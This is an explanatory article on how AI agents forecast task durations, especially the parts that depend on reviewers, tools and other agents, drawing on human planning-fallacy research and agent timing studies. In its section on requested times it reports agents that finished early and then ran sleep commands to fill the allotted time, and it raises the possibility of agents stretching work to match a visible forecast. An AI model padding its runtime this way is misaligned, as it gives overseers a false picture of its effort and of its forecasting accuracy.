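# Why AI agents misjudge the parts of a task that depend on other actors

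## What an agent has to estimate when others share the work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools to read files and run commands, and deciding what to do next based on the results. Agents now take on jobs that last hours or days, and whoever assigns such a job wants a forecast of how long it will take, what it will cost and whether it will succeed. The outcome depends partly on the agent and partly on other things, such as a slow test suite, an unavailable reviewer, or a second agent editing the same file. People tend to expect their own projects to finish sooner than they do, and they often overlook the effort of fitting separate pieces of work together. It is an open question whether agents also neglect the parts of a task that others control.

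### One ordinary task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The agent changes some code, runs the tests and gets a person's approval before the change is merged.

A language model cannot do this alone, because it only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists four things a harness must supply: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; an interface to tools; a way to manage what enters and leaves the model's limited context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Anthropic distinguishes the two in its coding product: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A forecast about an agent must account for both the model and the harness, since a different harness can make the same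 model faster, slower or more restricted.

The model acts by issuing tool calls, and the harness carries out each call and returns the result. Reading a file takes a moment, while a full test run can take many minutes. One of the tools may start a subagent, a second agent with its own context that works on part of the task and returns a summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) calls this a handoff, and uses the same word when one agent takes over another's unfinished work or when a harness condenses a long history so that the same agent can continue. The receiver may get much less than the sender had. In the experiments in *The Handoff Tax* (2026), one model continues a coding task that another began. The second model always gets the edited files, but it may get only a summary of how the first model produced them, or no record at all.

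An agent may also have to wait for approval. A harness has permission settings that determine which actions the agent may take without asking, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). When the agent does have to ask, according to OpenAI's guide for agent developers, *Guardrails and human review*, the software records an interruption instead of executing the action and saves the state of the run. Someone approves or rejects the request, and the run resumes from the saved state, which can stay in storage for as long as the decision takes.

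On the code-hosting site GitHub, an agent making a small fix may have to wait for people twice. It submits the fix as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the project. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the guide to the company's own coding agent, the project's automated workflows do not run by default until a person presses a button. If the project requires approvals, approval from the person who requested the work does not count, so a colleague has to approve the change. Both rules depend on settings. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced an option to start the workflows at once, because the default "slows down the feedback loop". GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that projects can let an AI reviewer give an approval that counts. The same one-line request can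 therefore take minutes in one project and a day in another, and the agent cannot tell from the wording how long it will take.

### Own work and the dependent part

An agent's own work is the steps whose time, cost and outcome depend on its reasoning and actions, such as finding the fault and writing the fix. The dependent part is every step where someone or something else sets the time, cost or outcome. Malone and Crowston's 1994 survey, *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities" and sorted the dependencies into types. These types fit agents well, but for forecasting it helps to group dependencies into four kinds, based on who or what the agent depends on.

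Tool delay is the simplest case. The agent starts the tests and cannot use the result until they finish. Malone and Crowston call this a prerequisite constraint, meaning that one activity must end before the next can begin. The duration depends on the machine and the length of its queue. The same test suite tends to take about as long each time, so past runs are a good guide.

An agent may also need an approval or a reply before it can continue, and a person decides when the answer comes and what it is. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that coding agents submitted to popular GitHub projects. The median time to a decision was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. The means were far longer, about 19 hours for Codex and more than 80 for the other two, because a minority of requests wait for days.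 These times include any rework, and the agents may serve different kinds of projects, so the figures do not rank the agents. Review habits also change quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in its sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to roughly 14%, the baseline for human-written ones. An agent that relied on the 2025 pattern would now underestimate how often it has to wait for review.

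In a handoff, whatever is passed on has to reach the receiver and be usable by them. Malone and Crowston list these requirements separately, as transfer and usability. The handoff itself may take seconds, but the problems come later, when the receiver repeats work or builds on a misunderstanding.

The last kind is another agent's independent action, which can matter even when neither agent is waiting for the other. For example, two agents may edit the same module, and the one that finishes second finds that its change no longer fits. *A coordination theory approach to organizational process design* (1997) describes how a computer manufacturer dealt with this problem among its software engineers. Each module of code belonged to one engineer, which reduced the need to coordinate, and engineers relied on personal knowledge of which colleagues used their code. An agent that has just started work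 lacks this knowledge. Some harnesses offer a substitute. For instance, agents in Anthropic's agent teams share a task list and can message one another.

### The arithmetic of a forecast

Suppose the agent's own work takes 30 minutes, the tests take 10 and the approval takes 180. A change that the reviewer accepts on the first submission then takes 220 minutes. But each submission has a 30% chance of being returned, and each return adds 15 minutes of work, 10 of tests and 180 of waiting, or 205 in total.

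A resubmission can also be returned. The chance of at least one return is 0.3, the chance of at least two is 0.3 × 0.3, and so on. Adding these chances gives the expected number of returns per task, 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + … = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The expected total time is 220 + 0.43 × 205, or about 308 minutes.

Suppose an agent overestimates its own work threefold, at 90 minutes, allows 10 minutes for the tests, and leaves out both the approval and the chance of a return. Its forecast is 100 minutes. The table compares this forecast with the expected time, which for each part includes the time that returns add to it.

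| Part of the task | Expected minutes | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own work | 36 | 90 | +54 |
| Tests | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Approval | 257 | 0 | −257 |
| Whole task | 308 | 100 | −208 |

In this example, the agent overestimates its own work and underestimates the task. The first error is realistic, since Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *AgentTime* that three recent agents mostly overestimated their own runtimes. The second is an assumption of the example. If the approval took 35 minutes instead of 180, the expected total would be about 101 minutes, and the forecast of 100 would look excellent despite still containing both errors. Checking only the total therefore cannot show whether an agent understands the parts.

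In this example, 70% of tasks finish in 220 minutes, another 21% in 425, and the remaining 9% take longer. The mean is 308 minutes, although no task takes exactly that long. An agent that answers "220 minutes" gives the most common duration but underestimates the mean, so a test has to specify whether the agent should estimate the typical time or the mean.

If the developer pays for computation and the run uses none while it waits, the approval adds three hours to the duration but nothing to the bill. Apart from the test runs, the bill depends on the agent's own work, which the agent estimated at 90 minutes when the expected time was 36. The same mistaken picture of the task therefore makes the agent's estimate of the duration about three times too short and its estimate of the cost of its own work about two and a half times too high. The reviewer's time is also a cost, and the agent has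 to make clear whether its forecast includes it.

An agent must also define what counts as success in its forecast. In the example, the reviewer always accepts eventually, so only the timing is uncertain. The chance of finishing is 70% within four hours and 91% within eight. Real reviewers also refuse work. In Nachuma and Zibran's data, 21.6% of the pull requests closed without a merge. They read 30 unmerged requests closely and attributed ten to disagreement over design and only two to incorrect code or failing tests. That sample is small and partly hand-picked, but it shows that an agent can be right that its code works and still misjudge the chance that it will be merged.

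### Four causes of the same error

Suppose an agent does leave three hours of approval out of its total. At least four different faults could lie behind that.

The agent may leave the dependency out of its plan, even when the project's rules are in its context and require a colleague's approval. Or it may include the approval but underestimate how long it will take, allowing one minute as though the reviewer were sitting at the screen.

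Third, the agent may get every part right but combine them wrongly. It might list 180 minutes for the approval but then add up only its own steps. More subtly, it might add 30% of the 205 minutes only once, forgetting that a resubmission can also be sent back, and get 282 minutes instead of 308. Or suppose two reviewers must both approve, they work at the same time, and each is equally likely to take 60 or 300 minutes. Each averages 180 minutes, but the later answer arrives after 240 minutes on average, because the wait is 300 minutes unless both take 60.

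Finally, the agent may not have the information it needs. If neither the request nor the files mention an approval, the agent can reasonably read the task as not including one. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) argues that missing information is the root cause of poor time estimates in general, because a model has no access to its own speed and no basis for estimating delays from tools, subagents and users. The argument is stronger for a bare model than for an agent in a harness, which can often check a clock and, with the right access, look up how long earlier reviews took.

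The term "dependency neglect" covers only some of these errors. It applies when an agent forecasts the dependent part of a task worse than its own work because it omits or underweights that part, despite having the information it needed. Leaving out a rule that is in the agent's context counts. Misjudging a wait counts if the agent had evidence of the usual wait and discounted it, but not if it had no such evidence. Mistakes in adding up steps count only if they specifically affect the dependent parts, since an agent that also drops steps from its own work is bad at adding up plans in general. Errors caused by missing information do not count. The distinction matters for correcting these errors because supplying a fact helps an agent that lacked it but may not help one that had it and left it out.

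### How to score forecasts

Bias is error that runs in one direction on average. For durations, the ratio of forecast to actual time is often a more useful measure of bias than the difference in minutes, because a 20-minute error matters little in a two-day job but a lot in a five-minute one.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. If an agent gives each of a hundred tasks a 70% chance of success, about seventy should succeed. Similarly, an agent that gives "220 to 425 minutes" as its 90% range for the example task is well calibrated, because 91% of such tasks fall inside that range. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the attempts that succeed than to those that fail. An agent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

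Three measures of success forecasts recur in the research. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast, a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A perfect score is 0, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score.

Expected calibration error measures only calibration. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the actual share of successes. The error is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. It depends on the choice of bins and is unreliable when they hold few cases.

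AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the forecasts rank successes above failures no better than chance, and 1 means every success had a higher forecast than every failure.

Take ten submissions, of which a reviewer accepts seven at once and sends three back, and two agents that forecast acceptance as follows.

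| Forecasts | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all ten | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% for the seven accepted, 85% for the three sent back | 0.22 | 0.29 | 1 |

The Brier scores are almost equal, but the forecasts have different uses. Forecasting 70% for every submission gives the right average but doesn't help a developer decide which one to check first. The 95% and 85% forecasts do help, because only the three failures got 85%. Although 85% was far too high for those three, a correction based on past reviews could lower it while keeping the order, which it couldn't do for ten identical forecasts because they have no order to keep.

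## What people get wrong when work depends on others

The idea that an agent might neglect the parts of a task that depend on others comes from research on people. Most of that research is about forecasting in general, including forecasts of work that people do alone. Only a few experiments vary how many people share a task, and hardly any vary how much those people depend on each other's work.

### Coordination neglect

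The term "coordination neglect" comes from Heath and Staudenmayer's (2000) paper *Coordination neglect*. An organization has to divide a task into parts and then integrate them. Heath and Staudenmayer argue that people's everyday theories of organizing focus mostly on dividing the task. People think hard about who will do what and much less about how the parts will fit together. They also concentrate on improving single parts, even when the value of each depends on the others. When they do try to integrate the parts, they communicate too little, partly because someone who knows a thing finds it hard to imagine a colleague who doesn't.

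*Interdependence, Perception, and Investment Choices* (Adner and Feiler, 2019) gives an example from the mobile phone industry. In 2000, Nokia forecast that more than 300 million handsets would be connected to the mobile internet by 2002. Nokia and the other makers had their 3G handsets ready in 2002, but only about three million were in service that year because other companies were late with the services that made the handsets worth having, such as secure mobile payment. The total did not reach 300 million until 2008.

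Cases like this show that the error happens but not how often. People remember Nokia's forecast because it failed, and they rarely write about bold forecasts when every partner delivered. Heath and Staudenmayer's paper has a similar limit, since it relies on cases and earlier psychology research and does not test forecasts.

### Adding people to a team

Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) ran two LEGO experiments on coordination neglect for *The team scaling fallacy*, and knew of no earlier published test of it. In the first, 267 executive MBA students worked in teams of two or four to copy a 50-piece figure. Only one member at a time could look at the model, so they had to tell one another what they had seen. At another university, 178 students saw the instructions and a picture of the figure, and each forecast the total labor for one team size. They could earn up to $2 for accuracy.

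The second experiment used a 188-piece set. This time, 197 outsiders and the 80 MBA students who were about to build the set each forecast how long teams of both sizes would take. The table gives the averages in person-minutes, so ten minutes of work by a team of four counts as 40.

| | Team of two | Team of four | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, actual | 36.3 | 52.6 | +45% |
| Outsiders' forecast | 22.9 | 30.1 | +31% |
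| Second experiment, actual | 72.4 | 111.5 | +54% |
| Outsiders' forecast | 50.0 | 47.1 | −6% |
| Builders' forecast | 34.1 | 42.8 | +26% |

The first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The outsiders expected the larger team to need more labor, and they forecast 63% of the actual labor for teams of two and 57% for teams of four. Their error grew from 13 to 23 person-minutes, but about two thirds of that growth would have occurred even if they had underestimated the labor for both teams by the same percentage.

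The second experiment is more convincing. The outsiders' average forecast hardly changed when the team doubled, and 84% of them expected a smaller proportional increase than the real one, as did 75% of the builders.

When Staats and colleagues asked the outsiders to explain their forecasts, 54% mentioned an advantage of having more people and 38% mentioned a drawback. Those who mentioned an advantage tended to expect a smaller increase in labor. However, the outsiders gave their reasons after making the forecasts, so the reasons may be justifications rather than causes. Larger teams also lose time when members slack off or quarrel. The experiments measured these losses together with those from coordination, so the forecasters may have overlooked something other than coordination.

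Staats and colleagues also analyzed 1,118 projects at a software company, where sales staff forecast how many hours of work each project would take. The median project used 3.9% less labor than forecast. Larger teams overran more in the main analysis, but the effect was small. Having 18 more people on a team (one standard deviation) was associated with an overrun about 3.5 percentage points higher.

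Even that figure needs care, because the link between team size and overrun appears only when the analysis holds other things constant, including the forecast itself. The plain correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. If two projects have the same forecast and one turns out to be harder, that one will tend to overrun and to take on more people, so difficulty could explain the link. The link remained when Staats and colleagues counted only people who had joined by a project's midpoint, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

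These studies also vary the number of people but not how much they depend on one another. Staats and colleagues leave open whether the error would shrink if the work were divided into separate modules with clear interfaces.

### The planning fallacy

People also misjudge tasks they do alone. The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named it in 1979, explained it by distinguishing two ways of forecasting. A person who takes the inside view works through the task at hand and imagines how it will go, while one who takes the outside view looks at how long similar tasks took.

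An inside view of a bug fix might include finding the fault, writing the change and running the tests, but omit the wait for a reviewer. If the last twenty fixes took a day each, an outside view would estimate a day, which already includes that wait even if nobody thinks of the reviewer. Reference class forecasting, which a later section covers, turns the outside view into a procedure.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis when they would submit it. The students expected to take 34 days on average and took 55. Only 30% finished by the date they predicted. When told to assume that everything went as badly as it could, they predicted 49 days on average, and fewer than half finished even by their own worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two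 semesters later. Still, students who expected to take longer tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

In another of their studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for the work, 3% were about problems that might come up and 1% about past problems. This fits the inside view, although students who mentioned their past were not measurably more accurate.

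A further experiment tried to get students to base their forecasts on past experience. They had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Students who received no special instructions expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Recalling how close to the deadline they usually finished made little difference, as students who did this expected to take 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also worked out what their usual pattern implied for this assignment and described how it might come about. Their forecasts and their actual times both averaged 7.0 days. Forecasts that were too late now balanced those that were too early, which removed the bias, but the typical forecast was still wrong by about two days.

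Recalling the past may not be enough to make a forecast accurate. Buehler and colleagues found that students explained their own missed forecasts by causes that were more temporary and more specific to the occasion than the causes they gave for a friend's. A supervisor's late reply is easy to explain away like this, and someone who treats each such delay as a one-off will leave the next one out of the forecast too. However, the students chose which episodes to describe and may have picked ones that really were exceptional.

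People are often less optimistic about others than about themselves. When 123 new students forecast when members of the uninstructed group would finish the computer assignment, they guessed 1.7 days too late on average, while the members themselves had guessed 1.3 days too early. The observers were also several times more likely to mention possible problems. So a person waiting for a colleague's contribution may overestimate the wait. But this pessimism may not be general. The members finished this assignment earlier than they said they usually did, so observers who relied on the members' past were misled.

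Some late projects involve no error of judgment. The planners of the Sydney Opera House expected in 1957 to finish it early in 1963 for $7 million, and a scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. Buehler and colleagues point out that promoters of public projects may understate cost and time on purpose to win approval. The sales staff in the software study were similarly tempted, because a lower forecast helps to win a contract. We therefore can't tell from overruns alone whether a forecast was mistaken or deliberately low.

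### Forecasts of shared work

A thesis or a short computer assignment is mostly the student's own work. In *The planning fallacy and group predictions*, Messervey (2002) studied people who either discussed a task or thought about it in silence before doing it together. In the first of three studies, participants overestimated how long a puzzle would take, perhaps because it was unfamiliar. In the other two, where they had an incentive to finish, they underestimated the time they would need. Discussion made their forecasts more optimistic.

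Buehler, Messervey and Griffin reported the same effect of discussion in *Collaborative planning and prediction* (2005), and suggest combining separate forecasts instead. According to an account in The Psychologist, people who forecast as a group thought more about their own skill and their teammates' apparent ability. How people think about the available time also matters. In *The Hourglass Is Half Full or Half Empty* (2005), groups that thought they had little time left made less optimistic forecasts than groups that thought they had plenty, although their deadlines were equally far away.

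None of these studies compares shared work with solitary work. A direct test of dependency neglect would ask the same people to forecast a task they do alone and a version of it that depends on others. The closest comparison appears to be in a master's thesis, Gharbi (2018), *Rational enough to know better, confident enough to ignore anyway*. In it, 23 pairs of students folded four origami figures, which they could divide between them, and then built a spaghetti and marshmallow tower, which they had to work on together. The students rated the tower as needing more coordination.

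People underestimated how long the origami would take and overestimated the tower, whereas if they neglected coordination, they should have underestimated the tower more. Individual forecasts for the origami averaged 9.0 minutes and the work took 13.2, while forecasts for the tower averaged 12.0 minutes and it took 8.7.

This is not strong evidence against coordination neglect. Every pair built the tower second, after some practice at working together. Most people have probably folded paper before but never built a spaghetti tower, and unfamiliarity may have made them cautious, as it may have with Messervey's puzzle. Both tasks also involved a partner, so neither shows how people forecast solitary work. But the result does show that the human evidence for dependency neglect is weak where researchers most need it.

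### Listing the parts of a task

If people overlook parts of a task, listing the parts should raise their forecasts. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes how Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested this in 2004. In one experiment, people forecast how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed the people they were buying for gave longer forecasts. Kruger and Evans concluded that people do not break tasks down finely enough on their own, so a list brings neglected parts to mind.

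Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that the effect of listing a task's steps depends on which steps are listed. They asked 152 students to estimate how long it would take to format a dictionary entry to match a printed copy. Mentioning quick steps (italics and boldface) made the estimates shorter than mentioning no steps. Mentioning a slow step (inserting phonetic characters) did not make them significantly longer than mentioning none.

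In another experiment, students predicted how long they would take to get ready for a date after a run. Those whose instructions mentioned an early step, taking off their running clothes, predicted longer times than those whose instructions mentioned the last step, putting on the clothes they had chosen. Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues infer that a list narrows attention to the items on it. If so, a higher forecast after listing does not prove that the person had left those items out before. The tasks were also imaginary, so the experiments show how listing changes forecasts but not whether it makes them more accurate.

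Other results are mixed. *Unpacking Planning Fallacy* (Huang, 2021) found that breaking down a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy among online workers. A conference poster by Carney (2023) reports that listing components raised time estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, meaning that it came from chance rather than a gap in knowledge.

Forecast ranges may be harder to improve than single figures. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, advanced programming students forecast how long they would take to finish whole projects and their subtasks. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' forecasts, where almost none should have been, and dividing the projects into subtasks did not help.

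A list can also leave out what people neglect. Project managers often use a work breakdown structure, which divides a project into small pieces and estimates each one. Staats and colleagues warn that because this method only divides the work, it could make forecasters more likely to overlook the effort of joining the pieces. They did not test this, but it suggests that a list is useful for studying dependencies only if it includes integration, waiting and handoffs.

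### When every part has to succeed

Estimating the chance of success is a different problem, because the forecaster has to multiply probabilities. If five partners each have an independent 85% chance of delivering on time, the chance that all five do is 0.85⁵, or about 44%.

In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel found that people preferred gambles that required several events to occur over single-event gambles with the same chance of winning. The usual explanation is that people overestimate the chance of several things all happening because they underestimate how quickly that chance falls as events are added.

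Adner and Feiler found the same tendency among 227 managers who valued a project that would be worth $100 million if all three of its components arrived on time and nothing otherwise. Managers who saw the separate chances of 70%, 30% and 50% valued the project at $26 million on average, while those who saw only the combined chance of 10.5% valued it at $15 million, although the risk was the same.

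Miscalculating the overall chance of success explains only part of this error. In a second experiment, all 885 participants eventually saw that the project's overall chance was 18%, but those who had first seen six parts with a 75% chance each still valued it about 17% more highly than the others did. Adner and Feiler think that seeing the high individual chances makes people confident, and that seeing the correct overall chance does not remove this confidence.

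More partners can make a worse project look better. Business executives valued a project that needed six partners, each with a 75% chance of delivering, at $211 million on average. They valued one that needed two partners, each with a 45% chance, at $139 million. But the two-partner project was slightly more likely to succeed (about 20% versus 18%).

In another experiment, Adner and Feiler had people play a game in which each player's payoff depended on the others' choices. The players said what they expected the others to choose. When Adner and Feiler showed them what those expectations implied in combination, the players chose more cautiously and earned more money.

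Participants in all these experiments knew about every dependency, so their error was in combining the parts, not forgetting them. The experiments don't test whether people judge a partner's chance of success differently from their own. They do show that breaking a task down can have opposite effects on different forecasts, since people may expect the task to take longer yet be more confident that it will succeed.

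### Why the explanations may not carry over to language models

Several explanations of the human errors depend on motives. A student wants the thesis to be over, a group member wants to look committed, and a salesperson wants the contract. A language model doesn't necessarily have any of these motives, but training could produce a similar bias if it rewards forecasts that people like to hear.

Explanations based on memory may not fit AI agents either. The planning fallacy is puzzling because people ignore delays they have experienced, but an agent starting a new session may have no record of earlier tasks to ignore. A rival explanation is that people do use their memories but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. That can't explain an agent's errors if its harness supplies a log with exact durations.

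Subagents may also lose time to teamwork in different ways than people do. Human teams lose some time to slacking and personal conflict. Subagents may not have these problems, but they still have to pass on information and combine results. A forecast that stays the same when agents join a task is therefore wrong only if the task actually takes more time.

Agents could still make similar errors for other reasons. Language models learn from human-written text, which includes optimistic project plans as well as complaints about late projects and research on the planning fallacy, and it is hard to predict which will affect their forecasts more. The agents in *AgentTime* mostly overestimated their own runtimes, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy. An agent that writes a detailed plan just before forecasting has that plan in its context and perhaps nothing about similar tasks, so it could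 take an inside view without any human motive.

### Signs to look for in an agent

The human studies are therefore most useful for identifying behaviors to check for. Each behavior below would be a reason to investigate, but most also have an innocent explanation.

- The agent's forecast of total labor or cost barely moves when people or other agents join a task whose parts must fit together. This is an error only if measurements show that the real figure rises.
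- The duration forecast rises when the prompt lists dependencies that were already in the agent's context. If it rises just as much when the prompt lists steps of the agent's own work, the agent is overlooking steps in general.
- The plan assigns every piece of work to someone but includes no time for combining the pieces, waiting for replies or redoing work that does not fit.
- The agent has a log of earlier delays and can report what it contains, but its forecast changes only after it works out what the log implies for the current task.
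- The agent describes each past delay caused by someone else as exceptional, even when the log shows that such delays are common.
- Actual durations often exceed the agent's worst-case forecast, and they do so more often on tasks with a large dependent part.
- The agent gives a chance of success for the whole task that is higher than the product of the chances it gives for the parts. This is an error only if the parts are independent, because parts that tend to succeed or fail together can have a higher joint chance.
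- The agent becomes more confident when the same overall risk is spread over more partners.
- The agent gives different forecasts for the same task with the same information, depending on whether the prompt says that it or another agent will do the work. People tend to be more optimistic about themselves, but an agent could lean either way.

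## How to check an agent's time estimates

A test for dependency neglect needs a baseline for how well the agent forecasts its own work. The best measurements so far come from tasks that agents do almost entirely alone. These measurements show how far recent agents overestimate their own runtimes and suggest some reasons.

### Forecast, run, time, compare

A basic check has four steps.

1. Start a fresh session, give the agent the full task and ask how many minutes it will take.
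2. Start another fresh session with the same model, harness and settings, and let the agent do the task. Set no time limit and leave the forecast out of the prompt.
3. Time the run with a clock outside the agent's environment, from the moment the agent receives the task until its session ends.
4. Divide the forecast by the runtime, and repeat the whole check for many tasks.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko followed this procedure in *AgentTime*. Their agents could look up the time while working but could not see or change the timer. Using the same provider throughout also helps, because runtime depends on how fast the provider serves the model.

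The geometric mean is the right average for ratios of forecast time to actual time. Suppose an agent forecasts 20 minutes for a task that takes 10, and 10 minutes for a task that takes 20. The ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the agent tends to overestimate. Their geometric mean (the square root of 2 × 0.5) is 1, which correctly shows no bias. To find the size of a typical miss in either direction, a tester inverts every ratio below 1 before taking the geometric mean. In this example, both ratios become 2, so the typical miss is a factor of 2.

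In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including the planning fallacy. They asked a model what percentage of time to allocate to a hypothetical project, then asked again in a prompt that added how far similar projects had overrun. A model that adjusted its answer too little counted as biased. They considered it infeasible to use true completion times, so the test measured how much a model revised its estimate, but not whether the revised estimate was accurate. The models came before today's agents, and the test is now mainly of historical interest.

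### Three agents on 222 tasks

*AgentTime* contains 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The tasks range from multiple-choice science questions to long projects such as replicating a research paper. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did every task once without a time limit.

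| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median runtime | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Forecast ÷ runtime (geometric mean) | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss in either direction | 3.8× | 2.9× | 2.6× |
| Slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

Sol's forecasts were the worst, but they are also the easiest to improve. They were about three times too high on average, so dividing each of them by three would remove the bias. Fable's forecasts typically missed by a factor of 2.6, but they were only 1.3 times too high on average because its overestimates and underestimates partly offset each other, and no single correction factor can fix that. Some of the scatter may come from differences in an agent's runtime between attempts and not from the forecasts, since each agent had only one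 attempt per task.

The slope shows how forecasts change with the length of the task. It is β in the line

log(forecast) = α + β × log(runtime).

With a slope of 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long. An agent that gives every task the same forecast has a slope of 0. Fable and Sol both have a slope of 0.89 (95% intervals 0.78 to 0.99 and 0.78 to 1.01), so a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast about 7.8 times as long. With Astra's slope of 1.12 (0.97 to 1.29), the forecast is about 13 times as long. All three agents' forecasts therefore grew roughly in proportion to the runtimes. An agent that always forecasts three times the true runtime also has a slope of 1, so a slope of 1 does not mean that the forecasts are accurate.

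An agent can also look accurate when its forecasts change little from task to task. In *Your agents are not time aware*, a preliminary study from August 2026, the same team gave two older agents tasks from ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. On average, Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. Opus's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time on 64% of tasks, and GPT-5.5's on 1%, but their slopes were almost equally low, at 0.24 and 0.19. Both agents guessed roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, and Opus happened to work for about that long. When Opus took less than 25 minutes, it overestimated about as badly as GPT-5.5 did.

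The higher slopes in October may come from the tasks as much as from the newer agents. *AgentTime* mixes quick questions with long projects, so an agent can get a good slope just by telling the two apart. On ProgramBench, every task is a substantial project, so the agent has to judge which projects are longer. Fitting the slope within each type of task, as well as across all of them, would test whether an agent can do that.

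More information did not consistently make the forecasts more accurate either. The team asked Opus 5 and Sol for time estimates based on the task prompt alone, then with the program's documentation, and then after the agent could explore the program with tools. Sol's estimates grew longer as it received more information.

### Clocks and requested times

Agents estimate time much better when they have a clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long its own run had taken. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that showed the elapsed time. The answers changed little when the agents had only their ordinary tools or no tools, because a session's history contains many clues, such as durations in test reports, dates on files and timestamps in logs.

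Removing those clues made the answers much worse. Sol's typical miss rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's reached about 2.6. For Sol and Astra, most of the error came from short science questions. Without these questions, the typical miss fell to a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra, so the agents could still roughly judge a longer run from what had happened in it. A tester could do about as well by counting the visible events in the transcript. In an earlier set of Claude Code runs, that count had a correlation of 0.91 with the runtime, compared with 0.86 for the agents' own reports.

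The timing of a tester's request for a forecast matters because an agent halfway through a task can see how long the finished steps took, a record it did not have at the start. A good forecast at the halfway point may only show that the agent can read its log.

Mentioning a time can also change how long an agent works. Another part of *AgentTime* gave the agents the same tasks and told them to work for a set time, between one minute and 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times.

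Much of Astra's extra time did not go into new work. Of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, 14 appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command, which does nothing until a set time has passed. Another 74 went back over earlier work, which may have been useful. For nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest.

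This is why the agent should not see its forecast during the run. An agent that can see "60 minutes" in its context might stretch ten minutes of work to fill the hour, which would make the forecast look accurate. The two older agents in the August study gave their forecasts in the first line of the session in which they did the task, so the forecasts may have affected how long they worked. Astra's results also show that keeping to a requested time is a different skill from forecasting. Astra typically missed a requested time by a factor of only 1.18, but its forecasts missed by a factor of 2.9.

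### Very short tasks and misleading difficulty

Garikaparthi tested four models on much shorter work. The 68 tasks included writing small programs, summarizing text and solving puzzles, and each was completed in a single response that took 1 to 90 seconds. On average, GPT-5's time forecasts were 7.0 times too high and GPT-4o's were 4.4 times too high.

Unlike the models that overestimated by 4 to 7 times, the other two, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, are much smaller and gave forecasts that were too low more than half the time. Their median ratios were 0.55 and 0.78, but their mean ratios were 1.48 and 2.66 because a few large overestimates outweighed many underestimates. Neither model's forecasts correlated significantly with the actual times.

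Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right about randomly chosen pairs, because the differences were large and simple rules of thumb worked. Garikaparthi then selected 11 pairs in which the task labeled harder finished sooner. In one pair, the programming exercise FizzBuzz (labeled easy) took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables (labeled trivial) took 20.3 seconds.

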